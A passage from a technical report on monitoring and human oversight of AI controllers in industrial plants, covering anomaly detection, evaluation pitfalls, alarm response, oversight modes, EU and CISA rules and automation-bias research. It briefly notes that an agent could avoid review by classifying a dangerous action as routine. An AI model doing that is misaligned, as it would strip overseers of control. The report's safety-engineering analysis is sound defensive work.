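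The distance can mislead when normal operation has several distinct states. If the tank is usually either nearly full or nearly empty, the average is a half-full tank, so that condition gets the lowest distance even though the AI has rarely encountered it. An unfamiliar input also does not prove that the AI's command is wrong. The distance would not flag a gauge jammed at 7 metres, because that reading is familiar, but the mass balance would reveal the fault during the next delivery.

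### The base-rate problem

Suppose a monitor checks the tank once a minute and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of checks. A year has 525,600 minutes, so there are about 526 false alarms. If two real events occur in that year and the monitor detects 95% of such events, it raises 1.9 real alarms on average. The share of alarms that are real is

1.9 ÷ (1.9 + 525.6) = 0.0036, or about 0.4%.

The monitor is right in 99.9% of normal minutes, but there are so many normal minutes that false alarms far outnumber real ones. Detecting every real event would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to one in 100,000 would raise that share to about 27%.

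Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for computer networks. He assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions that each left traces in ten records. Even with perfect detection, only two-thirds of alarms would be real at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 records. At one in 1,000, about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that people would stop responding. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the problem remained. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) describes the same problem in the inspection of physical structures, where damage is also rare.

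The 526 false alarms on the tank may interrupt the operator fewer than 526 times, because one odd delivery can trigger the monitor for several minutes in a row. This clustering also makes the most obvious remedy, averaging several readings before deciding, less effective. The table shows the effect of averaging when the alarm limit is always set to detect 95% of events that last for the whole averaging period. With persistent errors, such as those from foam on the fuel, readings within a period have a correlation of 0.8.

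| Averaging period | False alarms a year, independent errors | False alarms a year, persistent errors | Share of alarms that are real, persistent errors | Rise in level during the period at full inflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 526 | 526 | 0.4% | 0.3 m |
| 2 minutes | 0.06 | 108 | 1.7% | 0.6 m |
| 5 minutes | Practically none | 23 | 8% | 1.5 m |
| 10 minutes | Practically none | 9 | 18% | 3 m |

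Averaging two readings almost eliminates false alarms if the errors are independent, but real errors often persist from one reading to the next. Averaging also delays the alarm. With a five-minute average, the alarm could sound after the spill had begun, because the level takes only 200 seconds to rise from 9 metres to overflow. Detecting overfilling therefore requires a fast check on a direct measurement, while a monitor for leaks or wear can average over hours.

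### Scores on the SWaT testbed

Researchers often test detectors on data from SWaT, a small but realistic six-stage water-treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The data cover the plant's 51 sensors and actuators over seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks. About 12% of the readings in the test data are anomalous.

The usual measure is the F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of alarms that are real, with recall R, the share of anomalous readings that the detector flags:

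F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Many published scores for anomaly detectors use a procedure called point adjustment. If the detector flags any one reading during an attack, the procedure counts every reading in that attack as detected. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) tested this with random numbers instead of a detector. On SWaT, the random numbers scored 0.969 with point adjustment and 0.216 without it, where 1 is a perfect score.

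For example, suppose a program flags 1% of readings at random and an attack lasts for 600 readings. The chance that it flags none of them is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. Since one flag is enough to get credit for the whole attack, the program almost always gets that credit. If all attacks are that long, recall is close to 1. If 12% of readings are in attacks and the program wrongly flags 1% of the remaining 88%, precision is 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.0088), or about 0.93. The F1 score is then about 0.96, although the program uses no data from the plant.

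*Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (Yugay, Cui and colleagues, 2026) also scores detectors in two stricter ways. One gives credit for an attack only if the first alarm comes within five time steps of its start. The other keeps that deadline and counts each attack as a single event, so long attacks no longer dominate the score. TimesNet, KAN-AD and CATCH are neural networks, while the last two methods use linear regression to predict the next readings from recent ones.

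| Method on SWaT | F1 with point adjustment | With a five-step deadline | With the deadline, each attack counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesNet | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.005 |
| KAN-AD | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.005 |
| CATCH | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary linear regression | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Reduced-rank regression | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

Linear regression did better than the neural networks on all three measures and needed far less computing. But its score of 0.16 is poor. If the regression caught every attack in time, that score would mean about 11 false alarms for each real one, and if it raised fewer false alarms, it must have missed attacks.

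Neural networks can do better on some kinds of anomaly. In the same work, KAN-AD scored 0.77 on anomalies that change the shape of a signal, compared with 0.48 for linear regression, when each anomaly counted once. On another benchmark, *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) found that changing how the data is divided into windows can improve the results of deep detectors, so some of their weak scores may be due to how researchers ran them. An owner should try the simple method first and use a more complex one only if it performs better on the plant's own data.

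*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tests whether random scores can also rate well on several newer measures that have replaced point adjustment. The main test used 250 recordings, each with one anomaly, and measured how often a random detector came within 10% of the best real one. In a single attempt, it did so on at most 11% of recordings for any of the new measures. When Lyu kept the best of 41 random attempts, the figure rose to 98% for the affiliation F1 measure and about 60% for measures based on the trade-off between detection and false alarms, but stayed below 10% for most measures based on precision and recall. A supplier can therefore make a detector look much better than it is by running it many times and reporting the best result. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) proposes subtracting the score that a random detector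 would get.

Even a fairly measured test score is a poor guide to how many alarms will be real in a plant, because anomalies are usually much rarer there than in the test set. *PhaseNet++* does not use point adjustment, and its test set has 2,080 normal windows of data and 546 with attacks, about a fifth of the total. A detector that flags 90% of attacks and 1% of normal windows would have a precision of 96% on those data. If it checked one window a minute in a plant with two anomalous windows a year, its precision would be about 0.03%. Buyers should ask for the number of false alarms per week in ordinary operation, which can be measured without any attacks.

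### When normal operation changes

Anomaly detectors are subject to drift, like any other learned model. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors with thresholds set to flag 1% of the normal training data from the SWaT water plant. On normal data from the later test period, four of them flagged between 78% and 80% of readings. The fifth, GeCo, which automatically derives a model of the process, flagged 1.3%. The plant was operating normally, but its readings had changed too much since the training period for the other four to classify most of them as normal.

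The obvious response to drift is to keep updating the detector's model of normal operation. Shi and colleagues tested this on the industrial testbeds SWaT, WADI (water distribution) and HAI. Every hour, a program recalculated the normal pattern from a recent 12-hour period, but it paused while alarms were unusually frequent. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random attack reading gets a higher score than a random normal one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

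Updating raised one detector's AUC on WADI from 0.45 to 0.79 but lowered GeCo's on SWaT from 0.89 to 0.52, little better than chance. One attack on SWaT lasts about ten hours, long enough for a detector to learn it as normal during an update. A detector on the tank could learn a leak as normal in the same way if the leak went unnoticed for a week.

Shi and colleagues got better results by updating only the detectors whose errors stayed high for most of the recording, which they found with a simple screen. Across 15 combinations of detector and dataset, the average AUC was 0.751 without updates, 0.759 with updates to all of them and 0.809 with selective updates. The screen used the whole recording after the event, which a live monitor cannot do. It also worked poorly on a set of short chemical batches, where only 5 of the 17 updates it selected helped.

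Sometimes only the threshold needs to change. For one detector on SWaT, a threshold based on recent scores reduced the share of normal readings flagged as anomalous from about 80% to 3.3%, while still flagging 71% of attack readings. But a threshold can exceed its intended false-alarm rate even when the detector ranks readings well. On HAI, a better scoring method caught 72% of attack readings instead of 38%, but its false-alarm rate was 2.19% instead of the intended 0.5%. With a check every minute, that is about 11,500 false alarms a year instead of 2,600.

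The AI that controls the tank needs a drift check too. If its model predicts the level a minute ahead, a program can compare each prediction with the later measurement and run a CUSUM test on the errors. A slow increase in the errors suggests wear or a change in the fuel, and a sudden one suggests a fault or new equipment. Before accepting an update to the model, an engineer should compare the new data with the mass balance and keep the old model as a reference. Otherwise, a series of small updates could hide a large change.

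### What should follow an alarm

The right response depends on how likely the alarm is to be real, how much time is available and what a mistaken response would cost. Suppose an overflow would cost $5 million, and the independent trip fails to prevent one time in 100. An alarm with a 0.36% chance of being real then represents an expected loss of

0.0036 × 0.01 × $5,000,000 = $180.

If stopping a delivery costs $500, stopping for every such alarm is not worthwhile. Slowing the delivery for a few minutes might cost $50, which is worthwhile if it gives the operator enough time to prevent the overflow. If the trip is out of service, the expected loss is $18,000 and the delivery should stop. The decision therefore has to account for the state of the other safeguards.

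| Response | Suitable when | Example on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The evidence is weak and there is no hurry | One unusual residual at 6 metres |
| Warn | A person has time to investigate | The CUSUM test signals a loss of 40 litres a minute |
| Narrow the AI's permissions | Its inputs are unfamiliar, but the process is within its limits | The maximum inflow drops to a quarter and the highest set point to 8 metres |
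| Go to fallback | The AI's inputs or commands are clearly wrong, or a milder response has not helped | A PID controller takes over, using a second level gauge |

Narrowing permissions is especially useful because it has few drawbacks, and cutting the inflow to a quarter quadruples the time available. A program can narrow them automatically and move to the next response if nobody acknowledges the warning within a set time. Two alarms from independent sources, such as the mass balance and the test for unfamiliar inputs, justify a stronger response than two alarms from the same gauge.

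The response also has to fit the suspected cause. If the level gauge has jammed, switching from the AI to a PID controller that uses the same gauge doesn't solve the problem. The fallback needs another gauge, and if there isn't one, the valve should close. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) uses a language model to explain alarms raised by a separate detector. This could help operators find the cause faster, but they should check the explanation against the instruments before acting on it.

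The log should include even alarms that require no action. CISA recommends recording the AI's inputs and outputs with time stamps, under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines. After an incident, investigators can determine whether the AI or an operator issued a command, and which readings it was based on. The owner can also use the log to count false alarms and adjust the limits.

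A slow leak, a badly calibrated meter or an intruder who keeps changes small can cause deviations too small to trigger any alarm for a long time. With the CUSUM limit at 12, a leak of 5 litres a minute would take about seven weeks to detect on average, and the tank would lose some 345 cubic metres of fuel. A lower limit would shorten the detection time but bring back the false alarms.

A slower, separate check is better at finding small, persistent deviations. A deviation of five litres a minute adds up to 7.2 cubic metres a day, or 36 centimetres of tank level. An employee can find it by measuring the tank by hand and comparing the result with the delivery and sales records. Engineers should also calculate how much harm the largest undetected deviation could do before the next check. If the process cannot tolerate that much harm, it needs a tighter physical limit or more frequent checks,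 because a more sensitive detector would still miss deviations below its threshold.

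## Kinds of human oversight and what the rules require

A monitor's warning is useful only if someone can act on it. Companies and regulators often say a person will oversee the AI, but this can mean anything from approving each command to setting a limit once a year.

### Four modes of oversight

Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four modes. With a human in the loop, an action cannot proceed until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A human in command sets the goals, limits and escalation rules, and the system acts within them. With humans out of the loop, the system acts without routine human involvement, although engineers still build in safety limits and a fallback.

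| Mode | Suggested use | On the fuel tank |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Decisions with serious consequences, such as how to restore service after a failure | The AI proposes a delivery, and filling starts when the operator approves it |
| On the loop | Steady operation and predictive maintenance | The AI adjusts the valve while the operator watches the level and can close it |
| In command | Crises and large failures that involve political, legal or ethical trade-offs | The site manager sets the highest target level and decides which alarms require a call to an engineer |
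| Out of the loop | Actions too fast for people, such as balancing a power grid within milliseconds | The trip closes the valve at 9.5 metres |

The first two modes differ mainly when the person does nothing. The proposed action then goes ahead with a human on the loop, but not with a human in the loop. Waiting for approval is therefore safe only if the process stays safe in the meantime. If the tank's AI had to wait for permission to close the valve at 9 metres, a slow reply could cause the overflow. A better rule would require approval for commands that start or speed up filling, but let the AI slow or stop it immediately. For a reactor that needs cooling, the AI could start a pump immediately but would need approval to stop one.

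Approvals also have to be infrequent enough for a person to think about each one. The tank's AI sends 86,400 valve commands a day, which is too many for anyone to review, but an operator can approve the start of each of the ten deliveries.

Sharma and Pursiainen put people in command during crises, but note that stress and information overload impair human judgement. This is a good reason to set the limits and escalation rules before a crisis. They did not compare the modes of oversight in trials.

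### One person in several roles

A plant can use several modes at once or switch between them. On a single shift, the tank's operator is in the loop when a delivery starts and on the loop while the tank fills, but has no part in whether the trip closes the valve. Describing the whole system as "human in the loop" would hide these differences, so an owner should specify the mode for each type of action.

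*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also separates roles from individuals. In the paper's medical example, a radiologist is both a user and an overseer, using an AI to read scans, correcting its mistakes and reporting patterns of error to others.

They divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight corrects or stops individual outputs. Systemic oversight looks at performance over days or weeks and can lead to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. On the tank, the operator might provide real-time oversight, an engineer who reviews the AI's prediction errors every month might provide systemic oversight, and a safety officer might handle compliance. The engineer can discover that a valve has been wearing out for half a year, which the operator would probably not notice during one delivery, but a monthly review can't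 stop an overflow as it happens.

Giving one person several roles can create a conflict of interest. An operator who has to keep deliveries on schedule and also decide when to stop them may put the schedule ahead of a doubtful alarm. But dividing the work can leave nobody clearly in charge, a risk Gaube and colleagues found when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers. A plant can avoid this by naming one person for each decision and a deputy to cover absences.

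### What makes oversight effective

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By this standard, a record of 10,000 approvals is not evidence of effective oversight, because the approvals may not have prevented any harm.

Their framework builds on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* by Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), which lists four requirements. The overseer needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Gaube and colleagues restate the first two in practical terms. Overseers must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They must also be able to intervene, and the situation must allow a suitable intervention. For a physical process, these requirements amount to five conditions.

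| Condition | What the person needs | How it can be missing on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Power | An action that changes what the process does | The stop button has no connection to the valve, as at Buncefield |
| Knowledge | A correct picture of the process | The screen shows the same stuck gauge that misleads the AI |
| Time | A warning early enough to respond | The alarm comes 100 seconds before the overflow |
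| Competence | The skill to recognise a fault and run the process without the AI | The operator last filled the tank by hand two years ago |
| Authority | Permission to act without fear of punishment | Only a manager who is off site may stop a delivery |

Strength in one condition cannot make up for the absence of another. For example, an expert with full authority cannot help if the button does nothing. Small gaps also add up, so if each of the five conditions holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five hold together only about 59% of the time.

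Oversight is nominal when a person has the title of overseer but lacks what the job requires. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes reviewers who lack time, evidence or authority. Suppose an AI sends an engineer 120 maintenance recommendations in an eight-hour shift, and a proper check takes ten minutes. The engineer can check 48 and has to accept or reject the other 72 with little or no checking. The log will still show a human decision for all 120. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements create an illusion of control, because people are responsible for harm without having the means to prevent it.

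Kasneci and Kasneci recommend matching the amount of human checking to an action's risk. The AI could carry out low-risk actions by itself, show its evidence and ask for confirmation before medium-risk ones, and need independent verification for high-risk ones. They also suggest that operators explain important decisions in their own words. In the maintenance example, these measures could reduce the reviews to a number the engineer can manage. Their article is a perspective piece, though, and they do not estimate how common nominal oversight is or test the remedies.

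### Whether explanations are enough

Explanation tools are supposed to supply the missing knowledge by showing why an AI made a particular decision. CISA and its partners recommend exploring these tools, but note that they are meant to help AI developers understand a model. The agencies call their adequacy for operational technology "an open question". Gaube and colleagues are also doubtful, because research has found that explanations do not guarantee understanding or reliable intervention.

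An accurate explanation of an AI's decision can still mislead an operator if the sensor data is wrong. Suppose the tank's gauge sticks at 7 metres when the level is really 9 metres, and the AI orders full inflow. It would be accurate to explain that the AI increased the flow because the gauge showed a low level, and the operator might find this convincing. To catch such errors, CISA suggests training staff to check an AI's output against other sources, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses.

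Explanations also take time to read, so they are better suited to reviewing a new control program, when the old one can keep running for a week, than to responding to an alarm when there are only a few minutes to act. An operator facing an alarm probably needs the level, the flow and the valve position more than an explanation of the model's reasoning.

### The time test

An owner can check the time condition by adding up everything that has to happen between the alarm and the end of the danger. Suppose the tank's alarm sounds at 8 metres. At the greatest net inflow, the level rises 5 millimetres a second, so the time available is

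T = (10 − 8) ÷ 0.005 = 400 seconds.

The operator's response might take 300 seconds.

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 20 |
| Compare the gauge with the flow meter and find the likely cause | 180 |
| Decide, and warn the pipeline's control room | 60 |
| Send the command | 10 |
| Wait for the valve to close | 30 |
| Total | 300 |

The operator can stop the overflow with 100 seconds to spare. If the company installs a second supply pump, the maximum net inflow doubles to 0.2 cubic metres a second. The level can then rise a centimetre a second, which leaves only 200 seconds. At that rate, the tank overflows just as the operator finishes working out the cause. The operator still has the same screen, training and authority, but no longer has time to veto the AI's command before the tank overflows.

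The trip still works, because its valve closes in 20 seconds and the fuel takes 50 seconds to rise from 9.5 metres to the rim. But the operator no longer counts as a protection layer. With one dangerous overfill a year and a trip that fails one time in 100, the expected overflow rate rises from one in 1,000 years to one in 100 years.

Several changes could restore the operator's role. Lowering the alarm to 6 metres would bring back the original 400 seconds, but the alarm would also sound during many normal deliveries. A restriction in the pipe could keep the inflow at its old maximum. The cheapest solution may be to have the operator close the valve before looking for the cause, since noticing the alarm, sending the command and closing the valve take only 60 seconds. However, false alarms would then interrupt more deliveries.

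The test should use the greatest inflow that the equipment allows, because a faulty AI might order it. It should also use a realistic range of response times instead of a single average. If the operator's total response time averages 300 seconds with a standard deviation of 60, and the times follow a bell curve, about one response in 20 will take longer than 400 seconds. Allowing enough time for all but one response in 1,000 requires about 485 seconds, so the alarm would have to sound just below 7.6 metres even with the original pump. The owner should repeat the calculation whenever a pump, a valve or the AI's permissions change.

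### The joint guidance of 2025 and 2026

In CISA's December 2025 guidance, nine agencies hold people ultimately responsible for functional safety. They advise owners to limit how much AI actively controls operational technology without a human in the loop, and to involve operators and engineers in critical decisions. If the AI only gives advice, its recommendations can go through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. If it rewrites control logic, the agencies suggest adding points where a safety threshold, a reading from another sensor or a change of state requires human intervention.

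For monitoring, the agencies recommend keeping an inventory of AI components and the equipment that relies on them. Owners should also define a known good state, so that staff can tell when to restore the system from a backup. Every AI-enabled process should have a fallback, but the agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills needed to operate the fallback.

Their firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. On the tank, this would rule out a language model that decides whether to close the valve at 9.5 metres. It would not necessarily rule out an agent like the one Vyas and Mercangöz tested, which could start spare pumps but could not bypass the plant's automatic safety functions.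 The guidance does not define exactly what counts as a safety decision, so owners have to decide that themselves.

All of this advice is voluntary. The document states that it imposes no requirements and does not override existing law.

In spring 2026, the Australian cyber security agency (ASD's ACSC) and five partners from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which mainly concerns agents built on language models. The guidance is more restrictive than the 2025 document and advises organisations to use such agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A human should approve any high-impact action before the agent takes it, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, an agent could avoid review by classifying a dangerous action as routine.

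The agencies recommend sorting actions by their possible impact, likelihood and reversibility. If an agent drafts tomorrow's delivery schedule for the tank, people can easily correct its mistakes. Loading a new program into the valve's controller has a high impact, so a person should approve it first. Kersting and Benndorf's disc-sorting agent already requires the engineer to confirm each deployment.

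Two other recommendations fit physical processes less well. ASD's ACSC suggests having several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and adding human approval for high-stakes ones. But review by the same language model was a poor safeguard in the simulated chemical plant, so a simulation or a fixed rule is probably a better check.

The guidance also recommends that agents stop and escalate to a person when they are uncertain. This is sensible for most office software, but stopping a physical process can be dangerous, and Waymo's blackout showed that many requests arriving at once can overwhelm the people who answer them. An owner who follows this advice needs to check that the process can safely wait for an answer and that enough people will be available to give one.

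### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act of 2024 will require suppliers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, and to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. For a process that cannot stop safely, this would have to mean handing control to a working fallback.

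Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Together, the two articles address four of the five conditions. Neither explicitly covers the fifth, time, although oversight that always comes too late would be hard to call effective.

The Act requires oversight that suits the risk, the context and the system's degree of autonomy, but it does not prescribe any of the four modes. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that it does not prohibit fully automated operation. A grid controller can therefore act within milliseconds if people can still monitor it and take it out of service.

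Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. In critical infrastructure, these are AI safety components used in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. The list does not include petrol storage, so the same AI could be high-risk when it fills a drinking-water tank but fall outside this category at a fuel depot. A separate category covers AI safety components in certain regulated products, such as lifts and pressure equipment, that need third-party assessment.

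In July 2026, the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI used solely for non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation or convenience, does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

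An AI sold to reduce a waterworks' electricity bill is not a safety component if the worst it can do is waste electricity. If it could send untreated water to homes, it probably is one, however the supplier markets it. An AI whose mistakes an independent trip would normally stop is harder to classify. The supplier might argue that the AI's failure endangers nobody, while a regulator might answer that trips also fail. The introduction to the original Act adds to the uncertainty. It describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function, such as water-pressure monitoring. That description fits a monitor better than a main controller.

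The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules. It left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged, but neither applies to these systems yet.

| AI system | When the high-risk requirements apply |
|---|---|
| Safety components in the listed infrastructure | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| Safety components in products such as lifts and pressure equipment | 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 |
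| Safety components in machinery | Through the Machinery Regulation, by 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before the rules apply | Only after a significant change in design |
| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by noting that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), days before the original infrastructure deadline.

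The exemption for existing systems may matter more than the delay. Control equipment often lasts 10 to 15 years, so a private electricity company that installs an AI controller in November 2027 could run it into the 2040s without meeting Article 14, provided its design does not change significantly. The supplier may also keep selling identical units after the deadline. It is unclear how much retraining would count as a significant change, which could give owners a reason not to retrain an outdated model.

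### Machinery and aviation

The amendment also changed the rules for AI in machines such as factory robots. Originally, AI safety components in machines would have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation of 2023. Most of the AI Act, including Article 14, no longer applies directly to these components. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

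The Machinery Regulation, which is due to replace an older directive on 20 January 2027, requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning for a safety function. This would clearly cover a camera that keeps learning to recognise people near a robot, but it is less clear whether it covers a model that stops learning before the sale. A learning control system must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. For mobile machines that drive themselves, the regulation describes a form of on-the-loop oversight, in which a supervisor receives information remotely and can stop the machine or move it to a safe position.

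The transfer to the Machinery Regulation may leave a gap in the rules on who oversees an AI system. The Commission must carry over the AI Act's technical requirements, including human oversight, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. It does not have to carry over Article 26, which requires the system's user to assign oversight to competent people with authority. General workplace law still requires employers to train staff on their equipment, but it may not give a robot's supervisor the authority to stop production.

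Civil aviation has much more specific binding rules about people than Article 14, which mostly describes what overseers should be able to do and leaves the means to suppliers and users. Commercial airliners in the EU need at least two pilots, who normally have to pass a proficiency check every six months. Each pilot must have a control that quickly disconnects the autopilot, and the aircraft must warn the crew when the autopilot disconnects.

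The EU has kept this sector-based approach for AI in aircraft. When the Commission writes aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account. The 2026 amendment extends this duty to more parts of aviation law but sets no deadline for the new rules. For machinery, by contrast, the Commission has a fixed deadline for ensuring a level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

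Even detailed rules can fail if they rest on a wrong assumption about people. The two Lion Air pilots were qualified and had full authority over their 737 MAX, but they lacked training on MCAS and needed more time to respond than its designers had allowed.

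## How well people supervise automation

Rules on human oversight assume that a person can notice when an automated system goes wrong and take over in time. Psychologists have tested this assumption since the 1940s, mostly with automation far simpler than today's AI.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), an article about process plants and aircraft, describes how designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who has to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Automating the routine work also takes away the practice that operators need for the rare, difficult cases.

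An experienced operator adjusts a process in a few smooth steps, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. After a long period of only watching, an expert may control the process like a beginner. This makes it hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from the operator's clumsy correction.

The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. According to Bainbridge, operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An alarm at 9 metres on the fuel tank leaves the operator 200 seconds to understand the situation and respond.

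A company installs an automatic controller because the controller does the job better than a person, and then asks a person to monitor it. If the controller weighs more measurements than the operator can, and faster, the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

A good controller can hide a fault. A leak of 0.02 cubic metres a second would lower the tank's level by a millimetre a second. But if the AI opens the inlet valve a little further, the level stays at 8 metres and the gauge shows no sign of the leak. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and suspected that the most reliable ones might need the most operator training.

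The article is mainly an argument, supported by other people's experiments. Researchers have kept returning to it. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) reviewed three fields to see how well society had dealt with the problem. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to a related habit among safety engineers, who tend to treat variation in what people do as a liability. It argues that few of the usual remedies, such as procedures and training, would work at all without that variation. Variation is useful when, for example, an operator notices that a delivery smells of diesel and stops it, though no procedure mentions smell.

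### Watching for rare events

Bainbridge's claim about attention rests on work by Norman Mackworth, who studied why radar operators in the Second World War missed signals. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer that moved around a dial in small steps and press a key when it made a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and 26% to 28% in each of the next three half-hours.

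Bainbridge concluded that nobody can maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. This claim goes further than Mackworth's figures support, since his volunteers still caught nearly three-quarters of the signals after two hours. But they had about 24 signals an hour to keep them alert, while the tank's operator may see two real events a year.

Many experiments have reproduced the decline. *Meta-Analysis of the Sensitivity Decrement in Vigilance* (See, Howe and colleagues, 1995) combined 42 studies and found that people became less able to tell signals from background. *A Critical Examination of the Evidence for Sensitivity Loss in Modern Vigilance Tasks* (Thomson, Besner and Smilek, 2016) disputes that explanation and argues that people may instead become less willing to respond, which would also cause operators to miss more signals.

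People also miss things more often simply because they are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to find tools in pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

More reliable automation can therefore make its supervisor less reliable. Suppose a new model reduces the tank's dangerous overfills from ten a year to one, but the operator now misses 30% of them instead of 10%. With a trip that fails one time in 100, the expected overflow rate falls from

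10 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.01 to 1 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003 a year.

The better model still makes the tank safer, but an engineer who kept the old figure of 10% would calculate a rate of 0.001, which is a third of the real rate.

### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking too little on a system that usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested it in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), using a flight task on a computer. Volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They caught only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures.

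The volunteers could evidently recognise the failures, but they were attending to other things, which was reasonable because the automation rarely failed. An operator who also answers the telephone and prepares delivery papers is in much the same position.

Automation bias can lead people to overlook a problem because the machine didn't report it, or to follow a wrong instruction from the machine despite evidence against it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, found both errors in students doing a simulated flying task with accurate gauges in front of them. Students with a computer aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to report, compared with 3% for students who had only the gauges. Those with the aid followed its wrong instructions about 65% of the time.

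The finding has held up well, although the size of the effect varies. Parasuraman and Manzey's research review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Practice alone did not overcome complacency, and training or instructions did not prevent automation bias. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's review of medical software, *Automation Bias* (2012), estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, much less than the students' results would suggest.

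Kasneci and Kasneci describe how the problem could build up with AI. Each satisfactory answer makes the user rely on the AI more, and serious failures may be too rare to reverse this. They call the growing gap between actual and justified reliance "calibration debt". The tank's operator might check every AI decision in the first week and none in the tenth month, even though the AI has not changed.

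### How much automation, and how fast people can take over

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. As automation did more of the work, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people understood the situation less well and coped worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when the automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. For the tank, this is the difference between an AI that reports an unusual rise in the level and one that recommends or sets the inflow.

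This trade-off is well supported in laboratory tasks, often with students, but uncertain for trained crews. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, did not find it in experiments with licensed operators in realistic nuclear control-room simulators. Wickens and colleagues replied that those experiments had not properly tested for the trade-off.

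Driving research has the most data on how long people take to regain control. In *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues analysed 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds between the warning and the driver's first response. Drivers holding a phone or tablet took longer, and those who had already been through a takeover in the experiment were faster. Drivers on the road who have not had a warning for months may therefore be slower than this average.

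Average takeover times also don't show how slowly some drivers respond. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, let 26 drivers take over without urgency, and the times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Drivers also take time to regain control after touching the wheel. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

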